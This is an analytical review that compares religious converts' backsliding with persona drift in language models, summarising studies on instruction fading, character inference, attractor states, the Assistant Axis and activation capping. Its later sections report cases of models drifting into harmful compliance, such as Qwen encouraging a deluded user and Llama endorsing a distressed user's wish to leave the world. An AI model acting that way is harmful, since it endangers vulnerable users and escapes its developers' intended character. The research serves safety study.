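A survey of the general population contains few recent converts, so we can learn little about them from its averages. There are some signs that religious change differs from other kinds of change. Religious activity was one of only two groups of items in Kiley and Vaisey's study with a median φ above 0.6, and in their second study half of the data sets on religious behaviour supported active updating. They suggest that someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes her more likely to keep going. But Edelmann and colleagues found very little change in religious identification. Changes in religious life may therefore be rare but more likely than most to last.

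Studies that measure people before they convert are especially valuable, because converts don't reliably describe what they used to be like. In *Personality change following religious conversion*, sixty Slovak converts rated their current personalities and their personalities as they remembered them from before conversion. They thought they had become less neurotic and more agreeable, conscientious and outgoing. Some of this may be true, but we would also expect these answers from people who have learned to describe their earlier lives as a mistake.

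Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2021), in *Religion and the Development of Character*, used nine years of repeated surveys in New Zealand, with 31,604 participants. Patheos, a website about religion, describes all of these people as recent converts or deconverts, though 31,604 is more likely the size of the whole panel. According to the Patheos summary, future converts showed no change in personality before they converted. Afterwards they scored higher on honesty-humility (a trait that includes modesty and a lack of greed), conscientiousness and neuroticism. People who left religion began to change before they left, with honesty-humility rising and agreeableness falling.

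Patheos gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and says their degree and permanence are still uncertain. Its remark that they last at least nine years can't hold for anyone who converted partway through the study. Oddly, honesty-humility rose both in people joining a religion and in people about to leave one, which makes it harder to credit religious belief itself with the improvement.

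The rise in neuroticism conflicts with other evidence. A study by Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and colleagues, reported by PsyPost (2018), followed 711 Chinese people from 2009 to 2012. Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 converted. Their anxiety and stress fell, and they came to value helpfulness, honesty and forgiveness more. Patheos suggests that converts in New Zealand may feel isolated in a largely secular country, but Christians are a minority among Chinese people too. Anxiety over three years is also not quite the same as neuroticism as a trait, and 46 converts is a small group.

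The two studies agree more about timing. Hui's team found no sign that personality, values or psychological symptoms predicted who would convert, and in New Zealand the changes in personality came after conversion. This fits the idea that conversion, or the life after it, changes people, and that converts were not simply changing already. The shift in values in Hui's study is more relevant to a comparison with post-training, which is also meant to change values. Three years is too short to show whether the converts had settled around a new baseline or begun to return to the old one.

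People who leave a religion seem to change differently. Hui's team also followed Chinese Protestants over three years, and the British Psychological Society reports that those who lost or changed their faith showed no single pattern of change. In *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, a study of Germans and Americans, people who believed less in their religion's texts and teachings were more likely to have left it about eight years later. People may therefore do most of their drifting away from a religion while they still belong to it. But these people were leaving the religion they grew up in, and someone who chose a faith as an adult may lose it differently.

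## Why do converts backslide?

Backsliding, a convert's partial or full return to earlier conduct, beliefs or attachments, is very common. More than half of the people who joined the Unification Church in London left within two years. About two-thirds of Italian converts to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) eventually stop taking part.

Converts backslide for four main reasons: weak ties in the new community, the pull of old places and companions, old learning that the new learning never erased, and their own judgement that joining was a mistake. Several of these usually operate at once, but it is useful to separate them because some depend on years of further experience, which a model with frozen weights does not get. Old learning, however, might resurface in anything trained in two rounds.

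### Weak ties in the new community

Americans who convert to Islam often lose most of their old friends. For *Egocentric Conversion Social Networks*, Erin (2015) interviewed 30 converts in Michigan and Kentucky and recorded their personal networks before and after conversion. Only 57 of the 196 people in the earlier networks remained. The converts gained more new acquaintances, mostly Muslims, than they lost. Some of the losses would have happened anyway, since people move house and change jobs, but it is impossible to say how many because Erin recorded the networks of a comparison group only once.

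On Erin's account, a convert comes to feel like a Muslim partly because other people treat her as one. If her Muslim friends also know her family, the two groups tend to come to agree on what her conversion means. If they never meet, she may use an Islamic name and wear a headscarf with her friends, and use her old name and wear her old clothes with her family. Erin expects people who live like this to give up the new identity. White converts were more likely to have Muslim friends who didn't know their families, because their families tended to see conversion as a political act. Black converts' families usually treated it as a religious matter. One mother, who had wanted her son to stay a Christian, made him a couple of prayer caps.

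Only one of the 30 had left Islam, so the study can hardly test Erin's prediction. The woman who left does fit it, since her Muslim and non-Muslim acquaintances had no contact with each other, her mother told her not to convert, and her closest friend avoided the subject. But another convert, who also had a split network and whose father considered praying five times a day extreme, was still a Muslim. The woman had also married a Muslim at about the time she converted, so she may have been more attached to him than to his religion.

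Some of Erin's other interviews suggest a qualification to Berger and Luckmann's view that new converts need separation from people with the old outlook. One convert's sister had worried that there might be terrorists at the mosque. She changed her view of Muslims after getting to know the convert's Muslim friends, and enjoyed their company on a holiday in Florida. She still disliked the headscarf, and once refused to get out of the car at a shop until the convert took it off. Old companions who get to know a convert's new ones may do less harm to the conversion than those who stay away.

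The Italian Latter-day Saints are better evidence because more of them had dropped out. *Why Some Dropped Out*, a chapter in *Mormons in the Piazza*, draws on interviews, observation and published research covering fifty years. The church tries to keep its converts by sending two members to visit each household every month. In Italy, where many people worked and children went to school on Saturdays, some local leaders estimated that fewer than 20% of these visits took place. A senior church official reported that the steepest losses worldwide came in the first two months after baptism. That is roughly when the missionaries' daily attention ends, although some of those who left so early had probably been baptised in a hurry and never converted.

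One couple in the chapter had led a small congregation. The husband had joined after an intense spiritual experience while reading the Book of Mormon, and the wife had joined as a teenager. After several years they had young children, a struggling business and health problems, but the rest of the congregation was mostly single teenagers and older women. They made friends with other young families through a neighbourhood Catholic association, and within a few months they were attending the Catholic Church.

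An Italian church leader divided converts into those who joined for money or a visa, for friendship, or from conviction, and expected only the third group to stay. His categories are close to Kelman's compliance, identification and internalization. The couple don't fit the leader's prediction well, because the husband's conviction seems to have been real. The chapter argues that doctrine matters most before baptism, while the company converts keep matters most afterwards. It also warns against blaming departures on weak faith or bad character.

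The study can't be used to determine how many people left for each reason. Only the church's research division is allowed to survey members formally, and much of the testimony comes from people who stayed and explained why others had left.

### Old places and companions

Another Italian convert gave a lot of time and money to the church and married a woman from a strong Latter-day Saint family, but he also kept going back to his old community. His own relatives were devout Catholics who took wine seriously, and they made fun of him for refusing it. After several years he left both the church and his wife.

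The best-known study of how a change of surroundings affects behaviour is of heroin use among US soldiers returning from Vietnam. In 1971, as the United States withdrew its troops, politicians feared that thousands of addicts would come home, and the government commissioned the researcher Lee Robins to find out what became of them. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September and another 450 whose urine had tested positive for opiates. Her team interviewed 95% of them eight to twelve months after their return and collected urine samples from nearly all.

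In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms. Back in the United States, 10% tried heroin again, but just under 1% became re-addicted in the first year, or about 5% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. Robins's encyclopedia article, *Vietnam*, gives 12% for the first year, probably by mistake, since Points, a website on the history of drugs, gives 5% for the first year and 12% for the first three.

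Robins also compared the veterans with men who had been eligible for the draft but had not served. In their second and third years at home, drafted veterans were not significantly more likely to be addicted than these men. Civilian patients did much worse. Hall and Weier cite follow-up studies in which more than 90% of treated American addicts relapsed within a year. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that, in 1943 data from the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, only 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent six months after discharge.

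Part of the reason is probably the popular one, that civilian patients went home to the streets and friends they associated with heroin, while the soldiers had left theirs in Vietnam. But there were other differences. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and so cheap that men could smoke it. At home it was less than 10% pure and much more expensive, and injection, the efficient way to take it, frightened people. Most of the soldiers had also used it for less than a year. The veterans said heroin was easy to find at home, but they avoided it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their families and friends strongly disapproved. The few who became re-addicted and sought treatment did as badly as the patients at Lexington.

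The soldiers in this study had picked up a new habit in a strange place, among people they would soon leave, and most dropped it when they got home. Those who dropped it resemble converts who backslide, such as someone who converts on a year abroad and stops praying once he is back with his parents.

Their drinking is a closer parallel to backsliding. About one in four veterans drank heavily before Vietnam, but only one in six did while there. By the three-year follow-up, over a third were seriously abusing alcohol. Some heavy drinkers apparently switched to heroin in Vietnam and later went back to alcohol. Supply was again part of the reason they drank less in Vietnam, since the army allowed enlisted men only beer and many were too young to drink legally.

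The study shows how strongly price, supply and company affect what people do. It is much weaker evidence about what they value, because people can take heroin without believing in it. It therefore applies best to the parts of a conversion that consist of conduct, such as giving up wine.

### Old learning that survives new learning

Going home can also bring back responses that people seemed to have lost. The psychologist Mark Bouton and others have studied this mainly in animals. Suppose a rat learns in one box that pressing a lever brings food. An experimenter moves it to a different box, where the lever does nothing, and after a while the rat stops pressing, which psychologists call extinction. When the experimenter returns it to the first box, it starts pressing again, even if the lever no longer works there either. This suggests that the rat had not unlearned the connection between the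 lever and food.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the place where it was extinguished. According to *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a review of research on addiction, extinction leaves the original memory in place and adds a second one that suppresses the response. This second memory is tied to the setting where it formed, so it is much less effective elsewhere. *Minding the Gap* reports a related finding by Bouton and Robert Bolles that what animals learn first readily transfers to new settings, but extinction tends not to. The old response may therefore reappear in a place the animal has never seen.

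An old response can also return with time. Ivan Pavlov found that a dog which had stopped salivating at a signal might start again if he waited a while before testing it, as *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* recounts. A reminder can have the same effect, especially an unearned helping of the old reward. For this reason, therapists treating destructive behaviour in *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* stopped giving unearned rewards during one of their tests. An old response can also return because a newer one is no longer rewarded, as Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) describe in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

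All of these have plausible counterparts in converts. A man who gave up drinking among his new friends orders a beer in his home town. A woman who has not prayed to the Virgin Mary for ten years hears a childhood hymn and finds herself praying to Mary again. The Italian couple went back to the Catholic Church, which most Italians grow up in, when their new congregation no longer gave them the company they needed.

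Renewal requires no further learning. The rat starts pressing again as soon as it is back in the first box, so a change of setting might bring out old behaviour even in a system that has stopped learning.

The returning behaviour can be specific. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, the places where the rats responded still followed the pattern they had learned at the start, so the rats had not simply become more active. But in practice the return is often brief. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* argues that researchers on problem behaviour use "relapse" for temporary increases that disappear if treatment continues.

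The same distinction matters for churches. A 1980 study by David Roozen, summarised in a University of Notre Dame bibliography, estimated that 46% of Americans stop attending services for at least two years at some point in their lives, and that up to 80% of those who stop eventually return. Most of them were presumably raised in a church. Among Latter-day Saints, one study found that 44% became inactive and later returned, twice as many as stayed active all their lives. This pattern may be largely American. *Why Some Dropped Out* cites a Belgian scholar who says that nearly all inactive members outside the United States have left for good.

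However, lever-pressing is a poor model of values. A rat stops pressing because the food stops, whereas a convert may give up an old belief because he thinks it is false, even while it still brings him friends and comfort. He can also remember his reasons and repeat them to himself in his home town. Extinction research probably explains why a convert takes a forbidden drink better than why he loses his faith.

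### What remains after people leave a religion

Direct evidence that old values survive comes from people who have left religion. *Religious residue* (2021), by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compared religious people, former believers and people who had never been religious. Young (2020) describes its three studies in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*. The first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Religious people scored highest on measures such as how helpful they considered themselves, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

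The second study measured the behavior of 1,626 people. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and former believers gave more than the never-religious but less than current believers. Participants could also volunteer for an extra survey, and current believers gave more time to this than either of the other groups. The third study used the same nine years of New Zealand surveys as the research on converts' personalities. In any given year, a person was much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave it and stop volunteering.

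Young points out that participants in the first two studies had to state their religious identity at the start, which may have prompted anyone with a religious past to behave more religiously. She adds that volunteering can be an identity of its own. Someone who has run a food bank for years may keep going because they care about the food bank.

*Faith still shapes morals and values*, by Philip Schwadel and Sam Hardy in The Conversation, describes how their team continued this research by following Americans from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. People who had left religion cared less about security, conformity and tradition than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. The effect was strongest among former evangelicals, and it faded with time.

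People who leave may have been less religious than their neighbours all along, which would also put them in the middle. The fading counts against this explanation, because it isn't obvious why a difference that existed from the start would shrink after they left. Still, people who left long ago may differ in other ways from people who left recently.

A newer study found no residue. *Morality, Pirituality [sic], and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster, reports a survey of 1,304 American adults. Its measure of moral values showed no significant differences between current believers, former believers and people who had never believed. If religion made no difference to these answers, they can hardly show whether it leaves a residue. The result for spiritual well-being is stronger evidence against a residue, because current believers differed from the other two groups, but former believers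 did not differ from people who had never believed. Only 20% of the former believers said they had once been deeply committed, so many may have had little faith to leave a residue.

If the residue is real, it should affect converts both when they join a faith and when they leave it. Someone who leaves an adopted faith may keep some of its values, though most research on residue does not separate converts from people raised in a religion. Someone who joins may also keep parts of their earlier religion. *Why Some Dropped Out* mentions an Italian couple who had been Latter-day Saints for thirty years and still joined in their city's Easter festival, when people carried statues of the Madonna and John the Baptist into the square. It also mentions an active member who prayed in front of a statue of Padre Pio, a popular Catholic priest. None of these people had left the church, so old attachments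 can last for decades without causing a convert to leave.

### When former extremists return

Research on political violence gives a rare chance to compare the influence of old beliefs and old companions on backsliding, which here means returning to a violent group after leaving it. *Returning to the Fight*, by Altier, Boyle and Horgan, uses 87 autobiographies by people from more than 70 terrorist groups. Because many of these people left and rejoined, the books cover 185 separate periods of involvement.

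Altier and colleagues found that people were more likely to return to terrorism if they still held radical beliefs or had ties to others involved in it. Older people were less likely to return. After accounting for beliefs and ties, they found that marriage, children and employment generally did not make people less likely to return, at least in the short term.

This result shows that not all new attachments will hold a person in a new life. A wife and a job may keep a man busy without changing his mind about the cause, and his old comrades can still contact him. Stopping an activity is also poor evidence of a change in values, since some of these people had put down their weapons while believing everything they had believed before.

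The study's overall rate of return, 64.6%, is much less reliable. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman argues in *On Recidivism* (2021) that this figure comes from an unrepresentative sample and confuses the share of repeat offenders in that sample with the rate at which terrorists in general reoffend. People who write memoirs about terrorism have probably had unusually eventful careers. This objection applies less to the comparisons between those who returned and those who didn't, but beliefs and friendships may still have influenced return differently among people who never wrote a book.

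### Reflection and disappointment

Altier and colleagues had earlier used the same autobiographies to study why people left. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, they found that people left more because of things that drove them out of a group than because of attractions outside it. The most prominent of the things that drove them out was disillusionment with the group's strategy, leaders, other members or daily work. Burnout also contributed.

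Converts to Islam report some similar disappointments. *When Muslim converts don't stay converted* (Mayer, 2014) reports on a conference where researchers described people leaving after failed marriages, racism within the Muslim community and a lack of support. Some left quietly, and others never told anyone, partly out of fear. Interview studies will tend to miss people who keep their departure secret.

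Disappointment with people differs from rejecting a doctrine, though one can lead to the other. The clearest case of reflection in *Why Some Dropped Out* is an Italian bishop, the lay leader of a large Latter-day Saint congregation. His faith was shaken after he read a great deal online that contradicted the church's official account of its history. He told his family, all long-standing members, and some of them eventually left. Weak ties or a return of old habits don't seem to explain this, since the family's ties were strong and he changed his mind because of evidence.

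Reasons like these are hard to check because people usually give them in hindsight. People who leave can retell the past to suit their new outlook, just as converts do. A man who drifted away because his friends had moved may say ten years later that he saw through the doctrine. The congregation he left may prefer to say that he couldn't give up wine. Either account could be sincere, and both could be partly true. Interviews before, during and after a departure would help, but they are rare.

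Calling a change "backsliding" takes the community's side. To the bishop's relatives who left, leaving may have felt like correcting an error, much as conversion feels to a convert. People also disagree about which change counts as going back. Erin uses "reverted" for someone who has given up Islam and returned to an earlier belief, but Mayer explains that many Muslims use "revert" for a person who has just joined, because they believe that everyone is born a Muslim.

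## What changes in a model during a long conversation?

If a change of surroundings can bring out old behaviour in a rat without any new learning, it might do the same in a language model, whose surroundings are the text in its context window.

Each time a model writes a word, it runs the whole text so far through the same weights. This produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend on both the text and the weights and determine which words are likely to come next. A model's activations after a thousand words about a bereavement differ from its activations after a thousand words of code, and it may well write differently. In-context drift is any change in behaviour that happens in this way. Persona drift is in-context drift away from the Assistant persona, or from another character that a developer or user has assigned. Both disappear when the user opens a new conversation.

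Researchers have proposed several explanations for drift, and more than one of them may be right.

### Waning attention to early instructions

Companies that build products on a language model usually place a system prompt at the start of the context window. This is a set of instructions, such as "always reply in French", that the model is supposed to follow throughout the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots do so. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a set question and scored the answer with a short program. For example, they asked a copy with the French instruction what it does in London as a tourist, and the program estimated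 how likely the answer was to be in French.

The test used 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember. In a set of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its instructions, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, seems to contain one of the first uses of the term "persona drift".

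Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism was the cause. A language model contains many attention heads, components that draw on earlier text when the model writes a new token. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among all the earlier tokens. The share that goes to the system prompt, π, might fall as the conversation gets longer, which would weaken the prompt's effect. They tracked π in one attention head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. It stayed almost level while the chatbot was writing a reply, then dropped sharply when the next message arrived. If the added text were simply diluting attention, π would have fallen steadily during the replies as well. Their mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, is that text the chatbot writes itself stays close to the system prompt in the model's internal space, while another speaker's text moves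 the conversation away from it.

They also tried making the model attend more to the prompt. Their method replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the shares of all other tokens so that the total remains 1. If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the prompt's share rises to 0.2. The chatbot followed its instructions better, though it lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and it helped more in later rounds.

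These results make it likely that attention has something to do with drift. But the tracking alone shows only that attention and obedience fall at the same time, and it was done on a different model from the one that drifted. More importantly, waning attention can explain only why instructions in the context window fade. The Assistant persona comes mainly from post-training and is in the weights, so there is no early passage for the model to stop attending to. A model that drifts from the Assistant persona even with no system prompt must do so for some other reason.

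### Working out who is speaking

Pretraining rewards a model for guessing what kind of text it is reading and who is likely to have written it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the context as evidence about which character is speaking. A post-trained model starts with a low probability that its own side of the dialogue belongs to, say, a narcissist. Each narcissistic reply already in the context window raises that probability. Their formula is:

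log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here o(c|x) is the odds in favour of character c, given the text x. The constant b is the log odds before any evidence, and it is well below zero for characters that post-training suppresses. N is the number of earlier exchanges in which the model's side answered in character, γ sets how much this evidence counts, and α makes the evidence add up more slowly as examples accumulate. The term a·m applies when researchers push the model's activations towards the character, where m is the strength of the push and a is how much effect it has. In an ordinary conversation m is 0.

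Suppose that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no examples in the context, the log odds are −6, which is a probability of about 0.2%. Sixteen examples bring the log odds to −2, or 12%. The probability reaches 50% at 36 examples and 88% at 64. So the model's replies hardly change for a while, then change quickly, then settle at the new level. The formula also gives the tipping point, the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

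N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the same numbers and no push, this is 6², or 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They put up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in its context window, in which the assistant answered like a psychopath, a moral nihilist or one of three other characters. Then they asked a new question and recorded the probability that the model would answer in character. The formula's predictions for data it had not been fitted to correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and its predicted tipping points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

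The formula fits the results impressively, but the conditions suited it. The models were small, the formula describes averages rather than single answers, and every exchange pointed towards the same character, while ordinary conversations contain mixed evidence. The experimenters also supplied the replies in character, whereas in a real conversation the model writes its own. If a user's request draws one odd reply, that reply becomes evidence about who is speaking when the model writes the next one. Drift could therefore make further drift more likely, though Bigelow and colleagues did not test this.

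### Copying the other speaker

In Li and colleagues' conversations, the chatbot also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. When the partner was told to respond with lots of joy, the chatbot tended to become more joyful too. This copying may be another case of inference from context, since a partner's cheerful messages are evidence that the dialogue is a cheerful one.

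Two models that copy each other can reach a state that neither would reach alone. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe an example that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations where two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. One suggested explanation is that each copy returned a slightly exaggerated version of the other's warmth, but Ko and Geiping consider the phenomenon poorly understood.

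The researchers also looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and a program converted every reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style. In the first debates, each model argued with a copy of itself. Replies from different models began close together and moved apart over the debate, and each model's replies tended to end up in their own region, whatever the topic. The same happened when the researchers told the models to discuss the topic without taking sides.

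Their main statistic for this is weaker evidence than it looks. They report a separation score above 1 for every model, but the score is always above 1 by definition. Two models whose debates ended in the same region would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score below 2. The plotted paths, and repeated runs that finished in similar places, are better evidence.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards the region where its partner usually ended, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Models did not always adopt their partners'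 opinions. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, while GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it.

The weights therefore seem to affect how far a model moves and where it tends to go, although only the context changes during the debate. No humans took part, and most of the models were small or inexpensive. A human partner would probably interrupt many of these loops, because few people would keep exchanging slightly bigger compliments for 20 turns.

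### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues have measured drift away from the default persona in the most detail. They used their 275 characters to build a measure that can track this drift through a conversation, and applied it to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

For each character, Lu and colleagues used five different system prompts and asked the model the same 240 questions under each one, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model judged whether each reply was in character, and they discarded those that were not. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a single list of numbers, or vector, for that character. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

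Assistant Axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average of the vectors for all fully played characters

A reply's position on the axis, called its projection, measures how far its activations extend in that direction. A high value means that the model's activations are much like those it has when it is acting as the Assistant.

Pushing a model's activations along the axis changes what it writes, so the axis can be used to steer behaviour as well as describe it. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. A stronger push in that direction gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical style. In models that had only been through pretraining, a push towards the Assistant made them more likely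 to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and less likely to give themselves a religious purpose.

To study drift, they simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users. The models under test had no system prompt, so fading attention to early instructions could not have caused any drift.

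Coding and writing kept all three models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three well away from it, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues then looked at which messages were responsible, and found that the content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply well, with an R-squared between 0.53 and 0.77. (R-squared is the share of the variation a prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect.) The same message hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply, with an R-squared of 0.10.

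These figures suggest that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. The low figure for movement fits this, because the movement between two replies would depend on both of the messages they answer, and neighbouring messages are usually alike. A model that seems to be slowly losing its character may largely be following a conversation that is slowly changing subject. The model still partly shapes the conversation, because users respond to what it writes. A distressed user who gets an intense reply may write something more intense in return.

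Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept models near the Assistant. Models moved away when users demanded to know what the model was really experiencing, asked for writing in a particular voice, or confided something painful. One message of this last kind described a pottery class where the user's hands had shaken badly.

Distance from the Assistant makes harmful behaviour more likely, but a distant model isn't necessarily harmful. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of character and question, then followed each with harmful requests. Across the openings, the further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant were very rarely harmful. But a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel, although both were about equally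 far from the Assistant.

In one longer conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, its position had fallen a long way and it was calling the user a pioneer. In another, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

A model can also move back. Lu and colleagues began one conversation by telling Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which it did. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, its position gradually returned to the Assistant's range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport, though it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

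### Activation capping

If drift shows up as a low position on the axis, a program can watch for it and correct it. Lu and colleagues call their correction activation capping, although in practice it sets a floor:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the difference is −3, so the program adds 3v to the activations, which raises the position to 5. The part of h perpendicular to the axis doesn't change.

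The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values from 912,000 sample replies, some from the Assistant and some in character. This was about the Assistant's average. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that assigned the model a character to draw harmful replies, such replies fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the figure as roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When they replayed the worrying conversations with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the deluded user, and Llama recognised the other user's distress.

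The replays reused the original user messages, which kept the comparison clean but meant that the users could not react to the better replies. All the users were simulated, and Lu and colleagues point out that none of their three models was at the frontier or trained to reason at length before answering. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, so a company can apply it to its own model, but a customer who uses the model over the internet cannot.

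### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with programmers' sessions with coding agents, which may now last for hours and take thousands of steps. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers. Most of the sessions were real programming work. They took snapshots of the context at various points in each session. To test a model, they gave it a copy of a snapshot, told it to set the task aside, and asked it an unrelated question. They then discarded the copy so that the test could not affect the session.

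One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might reply that it has no preferences in a fresh conversation, but choose Python and explain why after a long session. Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual Assistant). Ding and colleagues compared each score with the same model's score after an equal length of meaningless filler, and called the difference the drift gap.

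They tested 23 models from ten organisations on snapshots from a single session of 1,242 user turns. For 17 of the models, the gap was at least 0.30 points. It varied a great deal even within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. The drift was usually there at the earliest snapshot rather than building up steadily over the session, and for some models it began almost at once.

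This could be consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues looked at a model's activations while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. A model could behave like the Assistant while fixing a bug and still answer more freely than usual when asked what it likes. A stated liking for Python is also a much milder kind of drift than encouraging a delusion. But the long session did cause some practical problems. In a separate test, models had to output a single command with no introduction. After the session, the four Claude models in the main comparison often broke this rule, and several other companies' models wrote far more than they had after filler.

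Compaction did not undo the drift, even though it replaces most of the conversation with a summary. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only −0.03 points from before to after. In the session studied most closely, individual gaps went up about as often as down. Text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the session's own text did, so the drift appears to come from real coding work in general. This may explain why compaction made so little difference, since the summary is still text about coding work.

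The size of the drift depends heavily on which judge scores it. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They did agree on which models drifted more, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. Newer models do not always seem to be steadier. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, at 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

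### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may not get steadily worse as a conversation goes on. The study compared three open models with a stronger one, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. At each turn, it measured how far each model's next-word probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and a personal anecdote. In another, it played a shop or airline customer with a fixed goal. The divergence rose and fell from turn to turn but did not keep growing.

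They describe this with a simple equation:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g tends to move divergence (D) up when it is low and down when it is high, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder. Divergence settles around the level at which these effects cancel out on average. This level was estimated by fitting a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next and finding where the line crosses zero, which is at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the level was about 20.4.

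Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a sign of a restoring force that pulls the model back. A simpler interpretation is that the divergence scatters around a fixed level, which is what happens when b is exactly −1 and the next value doesn't depend on the present one. Their estimates without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. This is the same pattern as in the settled dispositions model of survey answers, and it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message. But the rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and b can easily come out negative by chance in such a short series.

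Assigned characters can fade for much longer. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the four, also played the friend. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item, 54-point clinical scale of ADHD symptoms. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns and was still falling at the end. Leins and colleagues suggest that a customer's conversation with a shop keeps bringing up the goal, whereas the friend never restates what the student is supposed to be like.

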